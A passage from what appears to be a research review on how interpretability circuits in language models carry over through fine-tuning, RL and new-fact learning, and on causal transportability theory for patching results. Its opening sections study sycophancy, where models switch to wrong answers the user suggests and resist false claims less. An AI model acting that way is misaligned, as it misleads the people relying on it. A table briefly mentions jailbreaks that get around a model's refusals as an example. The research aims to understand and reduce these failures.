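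The circuit's reliance on letters may be part of the problem. When the hint gave an option's text instead of its letter, and the models had to answer the same way, patching reversed only 20% of the switches in Gemma and 15% in Llama.

Chen and colleagues seem to contradict this, because eight of their top ten opinion heads in Llama were the same for trivia questions as for multiple choice. But they studied a partly different set of heads, and a ranking doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the top heads. The same heads could rank highest in both formats but account for most switches in one and few in the other.

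The top heads also varied with the kind of pressure. When the user only asked "Are you sure?" without naming an answer, just four of Chen and colleagues' top ten heads stayed the same. Several of the new heads seemed to suppress the model's original answer rather than carry the user's.

The circuit also responds to correct hints, which limits its use as a target for reducing sycophancy. When Gupta and colleagues reduced Gemma-2-2B's attention to a suggested answer by 90%, they removed 75% of the caving that wrong suggestions added, but also 76% of the accuracy that correct suggestions added.

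### What carries over to the released model

A circuit can persist through post-training while its use changes. In chat format, the model used the inherited heads only after some assistant tuning or a suitable dialogue, and the final RL stage usually strengthened the hint's effect. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a larger model, for heads that signal that a statement is false. Silencing such heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, so they help the model resist false claims. When Meta updated the post-training of its 70B Llama model from version 3.1 to 3.3, sycophancy fell tenfold but these heads remained, so checking only for their presence would have missed the improvement.

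The inherited circuit also doesn't determine which questions a model will get wrong under pressure. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 model lines, mainly on moral questions. They gave each model a first verdict, had the user disagree, and measured how far the model gave way. They marked the speakers with plain labels that base models can read. In most lines, the models already gave way before post-training, which agrees with Gupta and colleagues' plain-text results.

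But the base model's pattern of yielding did little to predict which questions the released model would yield on. For Tülu 3 8B, predicting from the model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the error left after accounting for the model's answers without pressure. Predicting from the best alternative model trained from the same base removed only 19%. An auditor could therefore use the base model to decide which heads to examine, but would need the released model or its immediate predecessor to find the questions on which the released model is most likely to yield.

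## What fine-tuning on new tasks and new facts does to existing circuits

Gupta and colleagues traced the heads behind hint-following back to the base model. This fits what Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) had concluded two years earlier in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, that fine-tuning improves a model's existing circuits rather than replacing them.

### Keeping track of boxes

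Prakash and colleagues studied entity tracking with prompts that list the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and so on). The model must then complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". They compared Llama-7B with Vicuna, a version fine-tuned on chatbot conversations, and with Goat and FLoat, two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic. Goat's training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, while FLoat's changed the weights directly. Training on arithmetic raised accuracy on the box task from 66% to 82%, even though arithmetic has nothing to do with boxes.

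Prakash and colleagues used path patching in Llama to find a circuit of 72 heads, each at a particular token position. They then tested the same circuit in each fine-tuned model, mean-ablating all other heads and keeping every MLP block. They measured faithfulness as the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, Llama's circuit | Faithfulness |
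|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, without LoRA | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored at most 0.01. They are a weak baseline, because naming one of the seven objects at random would score 0.14, so keeping only 72 random heads evidently breaks the model. Still, the experiment directly tests whether an old subgraph works with new weights, which Tigges and colleagues did not test on their pretraining checkpoints. In the two arithmetic models, Llama's circuit scores higher than the full Llama model did. But the full models gained 16 percentage points and the circuit only 6 or 7, so more than half of the improvement depends on heads outside the circuit.

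When Prakash and colleagues searched for a circuit in Goat itself, they found one with 175 heads, including 54 of the 72 in Llama's circuit. This overlap is far larger than expected by chance. In the largest group of heads, for example, the two circuits share 27, while random sets of the same sizes would share about three.

"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms" takes the larger circuit in Goat, a version of Llama fine-tuned on arithmetic, as a sign that fine-tuning adds components. The size difference is weak evidence for this, because path patching ranks heads without setting a cutoff, and the paper started from 90 heads in Llama and 200 in Goat before pruning. Goat's circuit also scored 0.77 when run in Llama, well above the 0.66 of Llama's own circuit, so at least some of the extra heads must have been useful before fine-tuning.

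The evidence that the algorithm stayed the same is stronger. Some heads detect the position of the right object, others transmit it to the last token, and "value fetcher" heads use it to find the object and copy it to the output. If a group of heads carries this position, copying its output from a prompt where the answer is the third object into another prompt should make the model name the third object there. This happened in all four models, and each group had the same function before and after fine-tuning.

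Prakash and colleagues also ran Goat and Llama on the same prompt and copied activations from one model to the other (patching). Llama reached Goat's accuracy when given the output of Goat's value fetchers, so the two models' activations are still compatible after fine-tuning. It is less clear whether the value fetchers themselves improved. They come last in the circuit, so their output includes the effect of any improvements in earlier components, and patching the position transmitters also raised accuracy substantially.

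### Tasks that the base model does badly

Llama could already track boxes fairly well before fine-tuning. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that fine-tuning may have a different effect when the base model is poor at the task. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B directly on five kinds of mathematical problem. Full fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 18.3% to 79.2% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, from 15.7% to 91.5% on number sequences, and from 18.8% to 91.4% on least common multiples.

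At each checkpoint they used EAP-IG to find a circuit with 5% of the model's edges. They measured how much the circuits changed as

change rate = (1/n) · Σ (changes from checkpoint t to t + 1) / (size of the initial circuit),

where n is the number of steps between checkpoints and a change is a node or edge that enters or leaves the circuit. The rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes. New nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, and edges came and went mostly in the middle layers, while the early layers barely changed. The pattern was similar with LoRA and full fine-tuning, and in two larger models of 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning builds new circuits, mainly by rewiring existing components.

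The contrast between nodes and edges comes partly from how they are counted. A node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, so many edges can change while the set of nodes stays the same. Some of the edge changes may also come from marginal edges crossing the cutoff, which can happen even when the weights don't change, as in Makou and colleagues' copying circuits.

A practical test gives some evidence that the edge changes matter. Wang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the model again with LoRA, giving more trainable parameters to the five layers where the most edges had changed. Accuracy on sequences was 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when five random layers got the extra parameters. On addition and subtraction, it was 82.7% compared with 77.5%. Because the edge changes were concentrated in the middle layers, a fairer control would have chosen five middle layers without looking at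 the circuit.

These results conflict with the entity-tracking study less than they seem to. Both studies found that most components stay in the circuit, and Prakash and colleagues kept all the connections among the heads in their circuit, so their main test couldn't have detected rewiring. Another difference is that, before fine-tuning, Llama's circuit usually produced the right object, but Pythia's circuit for sums, like de Varda and colleagues' circuits for Italian, came from a model that was usually wrong. Pythia may therefore have had no working addition circuit for fine-tuning to preserve.

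### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The training method, as well as the task, may affect what happens to existing circuits. Fine-tuning often damages a model's existing abilities, and reinforcement learning (RL) seems to do less damage than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) asked in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* whether RL also preserves more of the model's circuits.

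One study trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, first with SFT and then with an RL method called Dr. GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. To find a circuit, the researchers trained a mask over the attention heads. The training favors heads whose activations, when copied from an altered question, change the model's answer to match that question, and it penalizes selecting too many heads.

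| | Original model | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the circuit | 297 | about 265 | about 296 |
| Share of all heads | 51.6% | 46.0% | 51.4% |
| Share of the original circuit kept | – | 52% | 68% |
| Share expected by chance | – | 46% | 51% |

The last row is not in their paper, but it follows from the circuit sizes. A random set containing 46% of the model's heads would contain about 46% of the original circuit. The SFT model's 52% is six points above that, or about 18 heads. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance, but it is little evidence that SFT preserved the circuit. The RL model is 17 points above chance, or about 49 heads, which is a clearer sign of overlap.

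The circuits also include about half of all the heads, so many heads of middling importance probably fall near the cutoff for inclusion. Without a second search in the unchanged original model, it's hard to say whether 68% is low or close to the most the method could find.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues also report how retention changed during the training runs that gave the best scores on science questions. SFT kept 63.5% of the original circuit after one epoch (one pass through the training data) and 59.0% after two, while RL kept 69.8% and then 72.5%. They don't give the circuit sizes at these points, so how much would be retained by chance is unknown.

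RL continued from the SFT model, so the comparison doesn't test the two methods from the same starting point. If the SFT model's circuit had already lost 48% of the original heads, RL can't have preserved all of the 68% found in the RL model's circuit. Some heads must have returned, either because RL made them important again or because the second search happened to select them. To separate the effects of the two methods, researchers would have to apply each to the original model and compare the results at equal accuracy on the new task.

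The circuits also come from chemistry questions, but Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured forgetting on other abilities, such as common sense and following instructions. A change in the chemistry circuit doesn't explain why a model gets worse at common sense. To explain that, they would need to find circuits for the older abilities and check whether SFT damages them more.

The RL model shared more heads with the original than the SFT model did and retained more of its earlier abilities, even though its outputs had moved further from the original's, as measured by KL divergence. This conflicts with a common explanation for RL's advantage, which is that RL keeps the model's outputs closer to the original. It also matters for monitoring a model during training, because comparing only the outputs would have made the SFT model seem less altered.

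Comparing activations can be equally misleading. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that activations in four fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 1B kept a cosine similarity above 0.96 with the base model's, but the sparse features extracted from those activations changed sharply. A circuit made of such features may therefore go out of date sooner than one made of heads, although some of the change may occur because the network that extracts the features no longer suits the fine-tuned model.

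Results from other models give some support to the idea that RL changes fewer heads than SFT. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) followed models during training for complex reasoning and found that SFT steadily added new, lasting heads to the circuits. GRPO, the method from which Dr. GRPO derives, switched relatively few heads on and off, and whether those heads remained depended on the reward. However, Rojas Nunez and colleagues found that circuits shrank under SFT, so its effect on circuit size seems to depend on the task or the method of measurement.

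### Old circuits while a model learns new facts

Developers also use further training to teach models new facts. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining several small models on invented biographies and searched for the circuits that recall those facts. In GPT-2 small, they also took the set of edges found at one checkpoint and ran that same set with the weights from the other checkpoints.

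Each circuit was scored by how often the right answer was among its ten most likely tokens. For about the first seven epochs, the score didn't depend on which checkpoint the edges came from. After that, every set of edges improved, but the sets found after this point ended up scoring 54% higher on average than those found before it. A circuit from early in training therefore still benefited from the new weights, but it lacked connections that the model had come to use. These circuits were large, with about a quarter of GPT-2 small's edges, and a smaller one might go out of date faster.

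### A new fact in the first or second step

Recalling a fact is only useful for reasoning if the model can combine it with others. To answer "When was Barack's wife born?" without writing anything down, a model has to find that Barack's wife is Michelle and then find Michelle's year of birth. In symbols, it combines

(h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) to get (h, r₁, r₂, t),

where h is Barack, t is the year, r₁ and r₂ are the two relations, and b is the bridge entity, Michelle. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, tested whether a circuit for such questions also works on facts that the model learns later.

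Researchers trained a transformer from scratch on 40,000 artificial facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but its two-step questions used only 95% of the facts. The researchers then tested the model on two-step questions that involved the other 5%. The model fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps but needed about a million to do well on the test, a delayed generalisation known as grokking. By then, its middle layers represented the bridge entity, which links the two facts in a question. The researchers checked this with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer.

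They then fine-tuned the model on 2,000 new facts about the same entities. The training data also included 8,000 of the old facts and the two-step questions that could be made from them, but no two-step question used a new fact. The model could use a new fact in the first step almost as soon as it had learned it. For example, if "Barack's wife is Michelle" was new and Michelle's year of birth was old, the model identified Michelle and then gave the year. When the new fact belonged in the second step, the model still found the bridge entity but failed to give the answer. To do so, it would have needed another long period of training or many more examples that used the new facts in combination.

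The circuit therefore transferred only in part, because its first half works on new facts but its second half works only on facts that the model was trained to use in the second step. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on an ordinary eight-layer transformer with a similar weakness. When a model learns a fact from a direct question, the entity is named in the prompt, so the lower layers can look up the answer and the upper layers only have to convert it into an output. In the second step of a two-step question, the entity first appears as an activation in the middle of the network, above the layers that could have looked up the answer.

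Their measurements fit this account. On direct questions, a simple linear map could predict the last layer's activation almost perfectly from the fifth layer's, so the upper layers did little more than convert one into the other. The fit was much worse on two-step questions. Training the upper layers on facts in the form of activations substantially improved results on the failing cases, as did giving the upper and lower layers the same weights, which lets the model apply the same lookup twice.

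But shared weights can't be a complete solution, because the model in He et al. already had them. They may help a model that learns all its facts in one long training run, but not one that learns new facts by fine-tuning at the end.

He and colleagues also found that test scores alone didn't predict how well a model would handle new facts. They trained another model with extra two-step questions that used the 5% of facts only in the second step. It eventually did well on the original test too, but the logit lens didn't show the bridge entity in its middle layers. After fine-tuning, it could recall new facts but not combine them with old ones. The logit lens can miss information stored in a form it can't decode, so the bridge entity may still have been present. Even so, inspecting the middle layers revealed a difference between two models that both did well on the original test.

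### The opposite failure in pretrained models

Pretrained language models have a similar problem with new facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) found that models couldn't combine two invented facts from separate fine-tuning documents unless they wrote out their reasoning. They had some success without doing so when both facts appeared in the same document or in the prompt.

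In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on new facts. The models recalled at least 97% of the facts but answered only 5–18% of the two-step questions that needed them. To test whether the information needed for these questions was somewhere in the model, Dai and colleagues copied the activation for the entity in the question from one layer to another within the same model. With the best choice of layers, this multiplied accuracy by 2.2 to 6.2, for example raising it from 12% to 50% on biomedical facts in Qwen2.5-7B. These figures are upper limits, because finding the best layers requires knowing the answers. But the copying added no outside information, so the models already contained much of what they needed, in layers where the reasoning circuit didn't use it.

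In that study both facts were new. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) changed only one. For example, Shi taught a model that a person is now a citizen of Japan, then asked for the head of state of that person's country. The new fact is in the first step, which was the easy case for He and colleagues' model. Three pretrained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters recalled at least 97% of the new facts, but each answered only about 30% of these questions correctly, compared with 51–54% on the same questions with the original facts.

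Shi located the fault by inserting the original model's activation for the name "Japan" at the point in the question where the fine-tuned model should have worked out the country. In a sentence-completion version of the test, this patch raised accuracy from 21–28% to 35–55%, depending on the model and the fine-tuning method. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. So the second step still worked, but fine-tuning hadn't supplied the new country in a form that step could use. When Shi added a training objective that pushed the activation towards this form, accuracy on the main test rose to 62–71%, higher than with the original facts.

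When the new fact was in the last step, the case where He and colleagues' model failed, the pretrained models answered correctly 81–89% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. They could often have done this without doing both steps, because the right answer is the word that fine-tuning taught them to say. Their errors also suggest this, since between a quarter and a half of the wrong answers to the other questions were the newly taught word, such as "Japan" when the question asked for a head of state.

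This doesn't explain why new facts worked in the first step in one study and failed there in the other. The new facts in Shi's study replaced old ones, and the old country was often still the closer match inside the fine-tuned model. He et al. added facts where the model had none, so no earlier answer competed with them. Their model had also been trained on two-step questions far more than a pretrained model is likely to have been. Neither study separates the effects of these two differences.

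Partial transfer is easy to overlook. Both kinds of model could still combine old facts, so repeating the original circuit test on the original prompts might reveal nothing wrong. Detecting the problem requires testing facts that the model learned after the circuit was found and checking each step separately. If the correct intermediate result is missing and inserting it restores the answer, as in Shi's experiment, the later step is intact. The later step has failed if the answer is wrong even though the correct intermediate result is present, as in He and colleagues' model.

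## Formal conditions for transporting a causal finding

Shi, like He and colleagues, learned how models handle new facts by running new experiments on the fine-tuned models. Nearly all the evidence on transfer so far comes from repeating an experiment in the new setting. Researchers can't do that when the new prompts don't exist yet or the developer hasn't released the new checkpoint. For such cases, the theory of transportability gives conditions under which they can calculate a causal effect in one population from experiments in another.

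Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set out the theory for fields such as medicine and social science. They complain that the literature on generalising from experiments mostly lists "threats", or things that could go wrong, and rarely states the assumptions that would justify a generalisation. They attribute this partly to social reasons, since citing threats makes a researcher look prudent, while stating an assumption invites others to attack it.

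### Setting a variable and observing it

The theory starts from a structural causal model, which has one equation for each variable. Each equation computes its variable from that variable's direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything outside the model. The notation do(x) means intervening to set the variable X to the value x. In the model, this replaces X's equation with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged.

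P(y | do(x)) is the distribution of the outcome Y after an intervention sets X to x. It can differ from P(y | x), the distribution of Y in cases where X happened to equal x. If sicker people are more likely to take a drug, for example, those who take it may do worse than those who don't, even though the drug helps.

Activation patching is an intervention in this sense because it overrides the output a head would have computed from its inputs. Recording that a head is active whenever the model answers correctly is only an observation, and an earlier component could cause both the head's activity and the correct answer.

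### Two cities

In Pearl and Bareinboim's main example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment in each age group. Researchers want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can average the age-specific effects using New York's age distribution:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z), summed over z,

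where z is age, P refers to Los Angeles and P\* to New York. This is the transport formula. The first factor comes from the experiment, and the second needs only a census of New York.

Now suppose that neither study recorded age, but both recorded language skill, which varies with age and has no effect of its own on the treatment or the outcome. Skill levels differ between the two cities. The Los Angeles result applies to New York without adjustment if the age distributions are the same and skill differs only because New Yorkers acquire it younger, but not if New Yorkers are older.

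The effect at a given skill level can also differ between the cities, because people with the same skill may be of different ages. Reweighting by skill could therefore make the estimate worse. Researchers can't tell from the recorded data which formula is right, because the same distribution of treatment, skill and outcome could arise whether skill matters or only stands in for age. To choose between the formulas, they need to know why the populations differ.

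### Selection diagrams

A selection diagram records this knowledge. Researchers draw the causal graph that the two populations share, then add a marker, S, with an arrow into each variable whose mechanism or noise might differ between the populations. In the first version of the example, the only marker points to age. In the version where New Yorkers learn the skill younger, it points to skill.

Leaving a marker off a variable assumes that its mechanism is the same in both populations. If researchers mark every variable, they don't assume that any mechanism is shared, so they can't use the experiment in Los Angeles to draw conclusions about New York.

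The transport formula can be used if the set of variables Z is S-admissible, which means that Y is independent of S, given X and Z, in the diagram without the arrows into X. Once someone has set the treatment and we know z, knowing which city a person lives in doesn't improve the prediction of the outcome. Researchers can check this by tracing every path from S to Y in that modified diagram and confirming that conditioning on X and Z blocks each one. A path through a common effect of two variables is already blocked, but conditioning on that effect can open it.

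The formula then follows in two steps. By ordinary probability,

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P\*(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z | do(x)), summed over z.

The treatment can't change anyone's age, so the last factor equals P\*(z). S-admissibility makes the first factor the same in both cities, so the Los Angeles value can replace the New York one.

The first of these steps fails if z is a variable between the treatment and the outcome, such as a biomarker that the drug affects. The researchers then need P\*(z | do(x)), the treatment's effect on the biomarker in New York. They can estimate this from observational data if no hidden factor influences both the treatment and the biomarker. Otherwise they may need a second experiment, but it only has to measure the biomarker.

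### A patching experiment with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher patches a name-mover head on IOI prompts and measures how far the logit difference falls, so a negative effect would mean that it rises. Here x is the patch, z is the prompt type and y is the logit difference. All numbers in this example are invented. The patch lowers the logit difference by 3.0 on average when the indirect object comes first (ABBA) and by 1.0 when the subject comes first (BABA).

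| Set of prompts | ABBA, effect 3.0 | BABA, effect 1.0 | Unseen type, effect between −2 and 3 | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, as in the study | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.0 |
| Mostly BABA | 10% | 90% | 0% | 1.2 |
| With an unseen type | 10% | 70% | 20% | 0.6 to 1.6 |

For the second set, the formula gives 0.1 × 3.0 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.2. A paper that reported only the study's average of 2.0 would lead readers to overestimate this effect by two-thirds. If it reported the effect for each type, readers could calculate the correct figure.

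In the third set, the known types contribute 0.1 × 3.0 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 1.0. The unseen type adds between 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4 and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so the total lies between 0.6 and 1.6. The width of this interval is the share of unseen prompts multiplied by the range of their possible effects.

The researcher needs a basis for that range, and typical prompts are a poor guide to it, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's worst cases for the IOI circuit showed. Logit differences have no natural limits, but if the researcher scores the probability of the right answer instead, the effect must lie between −1 and 1, which gives a safe though wide interval.

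The problem with language skill can arise here too. Suppose the researcher sorted the prompts by wording and never recorded name order. In the study, each wording appeared equally often in both orders, so the effect for every wording was 2.0. In the new set, 90% of the prompts with each wording are BABA, so the effect for every wording is 1.2. Reweighting by wording would give 2.0 instead of 1.2, even though the model hasn't changed. Franco and colleagues' results suggest this mistake is easy to make, because GPT-2's IOI circuits differed by name order and not by wording.

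### Why fixed weights do not settle the matter

When only the prompts change, every component works as it did before, and the only marker points to the prompt. Reweighting by prompt type is certain to work if z describes the prompt completely, down to the last token. But then almost every new prompt is its own type, and nobody has measured the patch's effect on it. A coarser description can leave out something that changes the effect, such as the name order or the object that changes hands.

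The circuit is an unreliable guide to what the description should include, because it omits paths that contributed little on the study's prompts or that the experimenters replaced with an average. New inputs can make these paths active. For example, DoubleIO prompts, which repeat both names, activate a path by which the extra mention weakens the model's preference for the right answer. A selection diagram based on the published circuit would lack that path.

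Drawing the graph of the whole model avoids that mistake but creates another problem. The theory relies on missing arrows to rule out differences between populations, and a transformer's graph has few of them because nearly every component can influence every later one through the residual stream. Researchers therefore have to experiment on varied prompts to learn which properties matter, and no set of experiments covers every property a future prompt might have.

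A researcher who has both the model and the new prompts doesn't need the formula and can patch the head on those prompts directly. The formula is useful when the researcher knows only the share of each type of prompt, for example because a company publishes those shares but keeps its users' conversations private.

### When training changes the weights

Fine-tuning changes the mechanisms themselves. Each component whose weights have changed gets a marker, which after full fine-tuning usually means every component. Adjusting the mix of prompts can't correct for this, because the patch may now have a different effect on the same prompt. If every component has a marker, researchers would have to work out the effect from data on the new model alone.

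The theory assumes that researchers can observe the target population but not experiment on it, which is often the case in medicine. With a language model, researchers can experiment on the new checkpoint if it is available, patching it as freely as the old one. Prakash and colleagues did something similar when they ran Llama's entity-tracking circuit inside three fine-tuned models.

The old experiment can still be useful if training changed only part of the model. If it changed only the weights of the patched head, the only marker points into X. Pearl and Bareinboim show that one can ignore such a marker, because the intervention replaces X's mechanism. Setting the head to a given value therefore has the same result in both models. The change from normal output may differ between the models, because the head's normal activation is different, but the researcher can measure the new model's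 normal output without intervening.

Or suppose that training changed the early layers and froze the rest. The frozen layers still map a given residual stream state to the same output, so findings about that step carry over exactly. To predict the effect of patching an early head, the researcher would also need to know how the patch changes the residual stream in the new model. This is the biomarker case, with the residual stream as z.

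Deciding where the markers go requires more than checking which components remain in the circuit. For example, the heads behind hint-following persisted through post-training, but the model used them differently.

Selection diagrams also record only whether a mechanism may differ, not by how much. The final reinforcement learning stage changed Tülu 3 70B far less than the 8B model, but the diagrams for both would have the same markers.

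### When no formula exists

*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) proves that some effects cannot be transported by any formula. In the simplest case, X affects Y, a hidden variable U affects both, and a marker points to Y.

Suppose an outside auditor has run patching experiments on an old checkpoint, but the developer gives her only logs of a single head's activation and the model's output on many prompts from the new one. She can't see the rest of the residual stream, which influences both the head and the output. Training has also changed the later layers, so the head may affect the output differently.

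The proof constructs two systems that a researcher couldn't tell apart using experiments in the old setting and logs from the new one. Every variable is 0 or 1, U is a coin flip, and X normally copies U. In the old setting, both systems output 1 when X and U differ and 0 otherwise, so every experiment there gives the same result for both. In the new setting, the first system outputs 1 when X and U are the same and 0 otherwise, while the second always outputs 1. As long as X copies U, both output 1 every time, so their logs are identical.

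But if someone forces X to be 1 in the new setting, the first system outputs 1 only half the time, while the second still outputs 1 every time. A formula that used only the old experiments and the new logs would give the same answer for both, so it would be wrong for at least one.

More detailed logs of a neural network might not show the effect of changing a head's activation. The head's inputs fully determine its activation, so the logs would never contain two runs with the same inputs and different activations. To find the effect, researchers have to patch the activation or make further assumptions about how the network works.

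Bareinboim and Pearl also give an algorithm that returns a transport formula for any selection diagram that allows one. The algorithm fails only when the diagram contains an "s-hedge", a more general version of the pattern above, and they prove that no formula exists in that case. The algorithm is therefore complete, unlike their earlier graphical test, which could miss transportable effects.

Completeness doesn't guarantee that the diagram is correct. The result also assumes nothing about the form of the equations, so researchers who know that some effects add up without interacting may be able to transport more findings. When they can't calculate an exact value, they may still be able to find limits for it, as in the example with the unseen prompts.

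### What an experiment establishes before anyone transports it

An effect can be transported only if the original experiment measured it. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that claims in interpretability papers often go beyond what the methods can establish. They sort evidence by the three rungs of Pearl's causal ladder. The table applies the ladder to a model that refuses harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around the refusal.

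| Rung | Question | Example | What doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does A go with B? | A classifier can predict refusal from a layer's activations | That this layer produces the refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing A change B? | Replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses | That this is the only mechanism, or that the change works on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | For this input, would changing A have changed B? | On one successful jailbreak, a certain change would have caused a refusal | That the same change works on other prompts |

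Evidence on one rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. Activation patching is on the intervention rung. Calling a result "the circuit" suggests that no other circuit would work, which patching alone can't show. In Makou and colleagues' copying experiments, for example, each search returned one of several circuits that worked about equally well.

Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims about language models unverifiable without further supervision. This seems too pessimistic for simple cases. A researcher can run the same prompt through the same weights with and without a patch, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice under identical conditions. The difficulty is deciding what to hold fixed. If disabling a name-mover head makes a backup head take over, whether the name-mover head was necessary depends on whether the backup head is allowed to respond. One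 question they leave open is when patching a transformer gives a true counterfactual.

### A survey of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers to find out how often wording and evidence diverge. They rated the rung of each claim's method and the rung its wording implied. The wording implied a higher rung than the method for 53.5% of the 185 claims they could score. Among the 16 papers on circuit discovery, this share averaged 64%.

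Claude Opus 4.5 made the main set of these ratings with some human oversight, and seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then rated all the claims again. The researchers measured agreement among the seven with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.66 for the method's rung and 0.56 for the wording's rung, and the researchers had set 0.6 in advance as the threshold for substantial agreement. It was 0.11 for the models' confidence in their own ratings.

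The headline share of claims with overly strong wording is therefore uncertain, ranging from 34% to 66% depending on which model rated them. Opus 4.5's ratings gave 42% with a fixed prompt, well below the 53.5% in its main set of ratings. The ratings may also be less reliable than the agreement between models suggests, because the models learned from much of the same text.

The survey's result depends a lot on how one reads a few common words. The raters' guide put "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. When they stopped counting 12 claims whose rating rested only on conventional phrasing, the figure fell to 47%. They say the survey measures how readers could interpret the wording and doesn't show that the findings are wrong.

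The survey also doesn't measure transfer. Researchers can run an intervention, correctly describe it as one, and still assume that the effect holds for prompts they never tested. Joshi and colleagues say this pattern is common, but their score compares only rungs, so it doesn't show how common.

### Predicting when an edit will generalise

Model editing changes a model's weights to alter a particular fact or behaviour. Edits often work on the prompts used to make them but fail on paraphrases. Joshi and colleagues attribute such failures to unexamined transport assumptions. They propose using transport conditions to predict, before an edit is made, which prompts it will generalise to, but they haven't tested this.

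In Shi's experiments, the models often failed to use a new fact as the first of two steps. To predict this, a researcher would have had to know that the second step requires the fact in a form that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't supply, which Shi discovered only after the edit.

A fair test would finalize the selection diagram before the edit and compare its predictions with those of a simpler rule, such as that the edit will work on prompts that resemble the training examples. If the diagram's predictions were no more accurate, drawing it would have little practical value for editing.

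### The pragmatic alternative

Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs this kind of theory. Nanda and colleagues argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should choose proxy tasks where success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal, then judge a method by its results on those tasks, not by internal measures such as how well it reconstructs a model's activations.

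Joshi and colleagues agree that such internal measures are weak evidence, but reply that success on a proxy task matters only if the method has found something that is also relevant outside that task. Several internal explanations could produce the same success, and some would fail on the real goal. Their example is classifiers trained on sparse features, which did badly when the kind of input changed. They think the training data hadn't determined which features would generalise, and that the theory would have made the failure predictable.

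The reply shows that the pragmatic approach relies on a transport assumption, but not that stating the assumption formally improves predictions. A pragmatist can add altered inputs to the proxy task, and Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive testing of this kind addresses part of the problem. They also say that nobody has yet checked whether their framework can predict failures.

Earlier results on predicting a model's errors are mixed. On altered inputs, Huang and colleagues' test of a known mechanism usually predicted errors better than the model's confidence did. But in de Varda and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, a simple measure of uncertainty was a better predictor than use of the digit circuit.

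The choice between the two approaches depends largely on whether researchers can sample the conditions in which people will use the model. When they can, a direct test is simpler and requires fewer assumptions. Otherwise, even a pragmatist has to assume that the proxy resembles those conditions, and a selection diagram at least makes that assumption explicit.

### Intervals when there are no data from the target

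The transport formula needs some information about the target, even if only its mix of prompts. In *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026) consider targets with no such information, and effects for which no formula exists. Instead of an exact value, they calculate an interval that must contain the true effect if their assumptions hold.

One approach assumes that the two populations share a causal graph and differ only in known mechanisms, as in a selection diagram. It also limits how far those mechanisms and the noise may shift, which defines a set of possible targets. It then looks for a single map that converts the source's behaviour under every intervention into the target's. Since there are no target data, it chooses the map with the smallest worst-case error across the possible targets. The limits on the shift and the map's remaining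 error determine the width of the interval.

Suppose, for example, that a cause X and an effect Y are related in the source by Y = 2X + noise, where the noise averages zero. Setting X to 1 gives an average Y of 2. If the coefficient in the target may differ by up to 0.5 and the average noise by up to 0.2, then setting X to 1 gives an average Y between 1.3 and 2.7 in every target within those limits. If the coefficient has actually fallen to 1, the average is about 1, which is outside that interval.

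Felekis and colleagues work out their bounds for linear models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. Their general bound on the change in total effects is

α ≤ ‖A‖ · (γ + γ² + … + γᵈ⁻¹),

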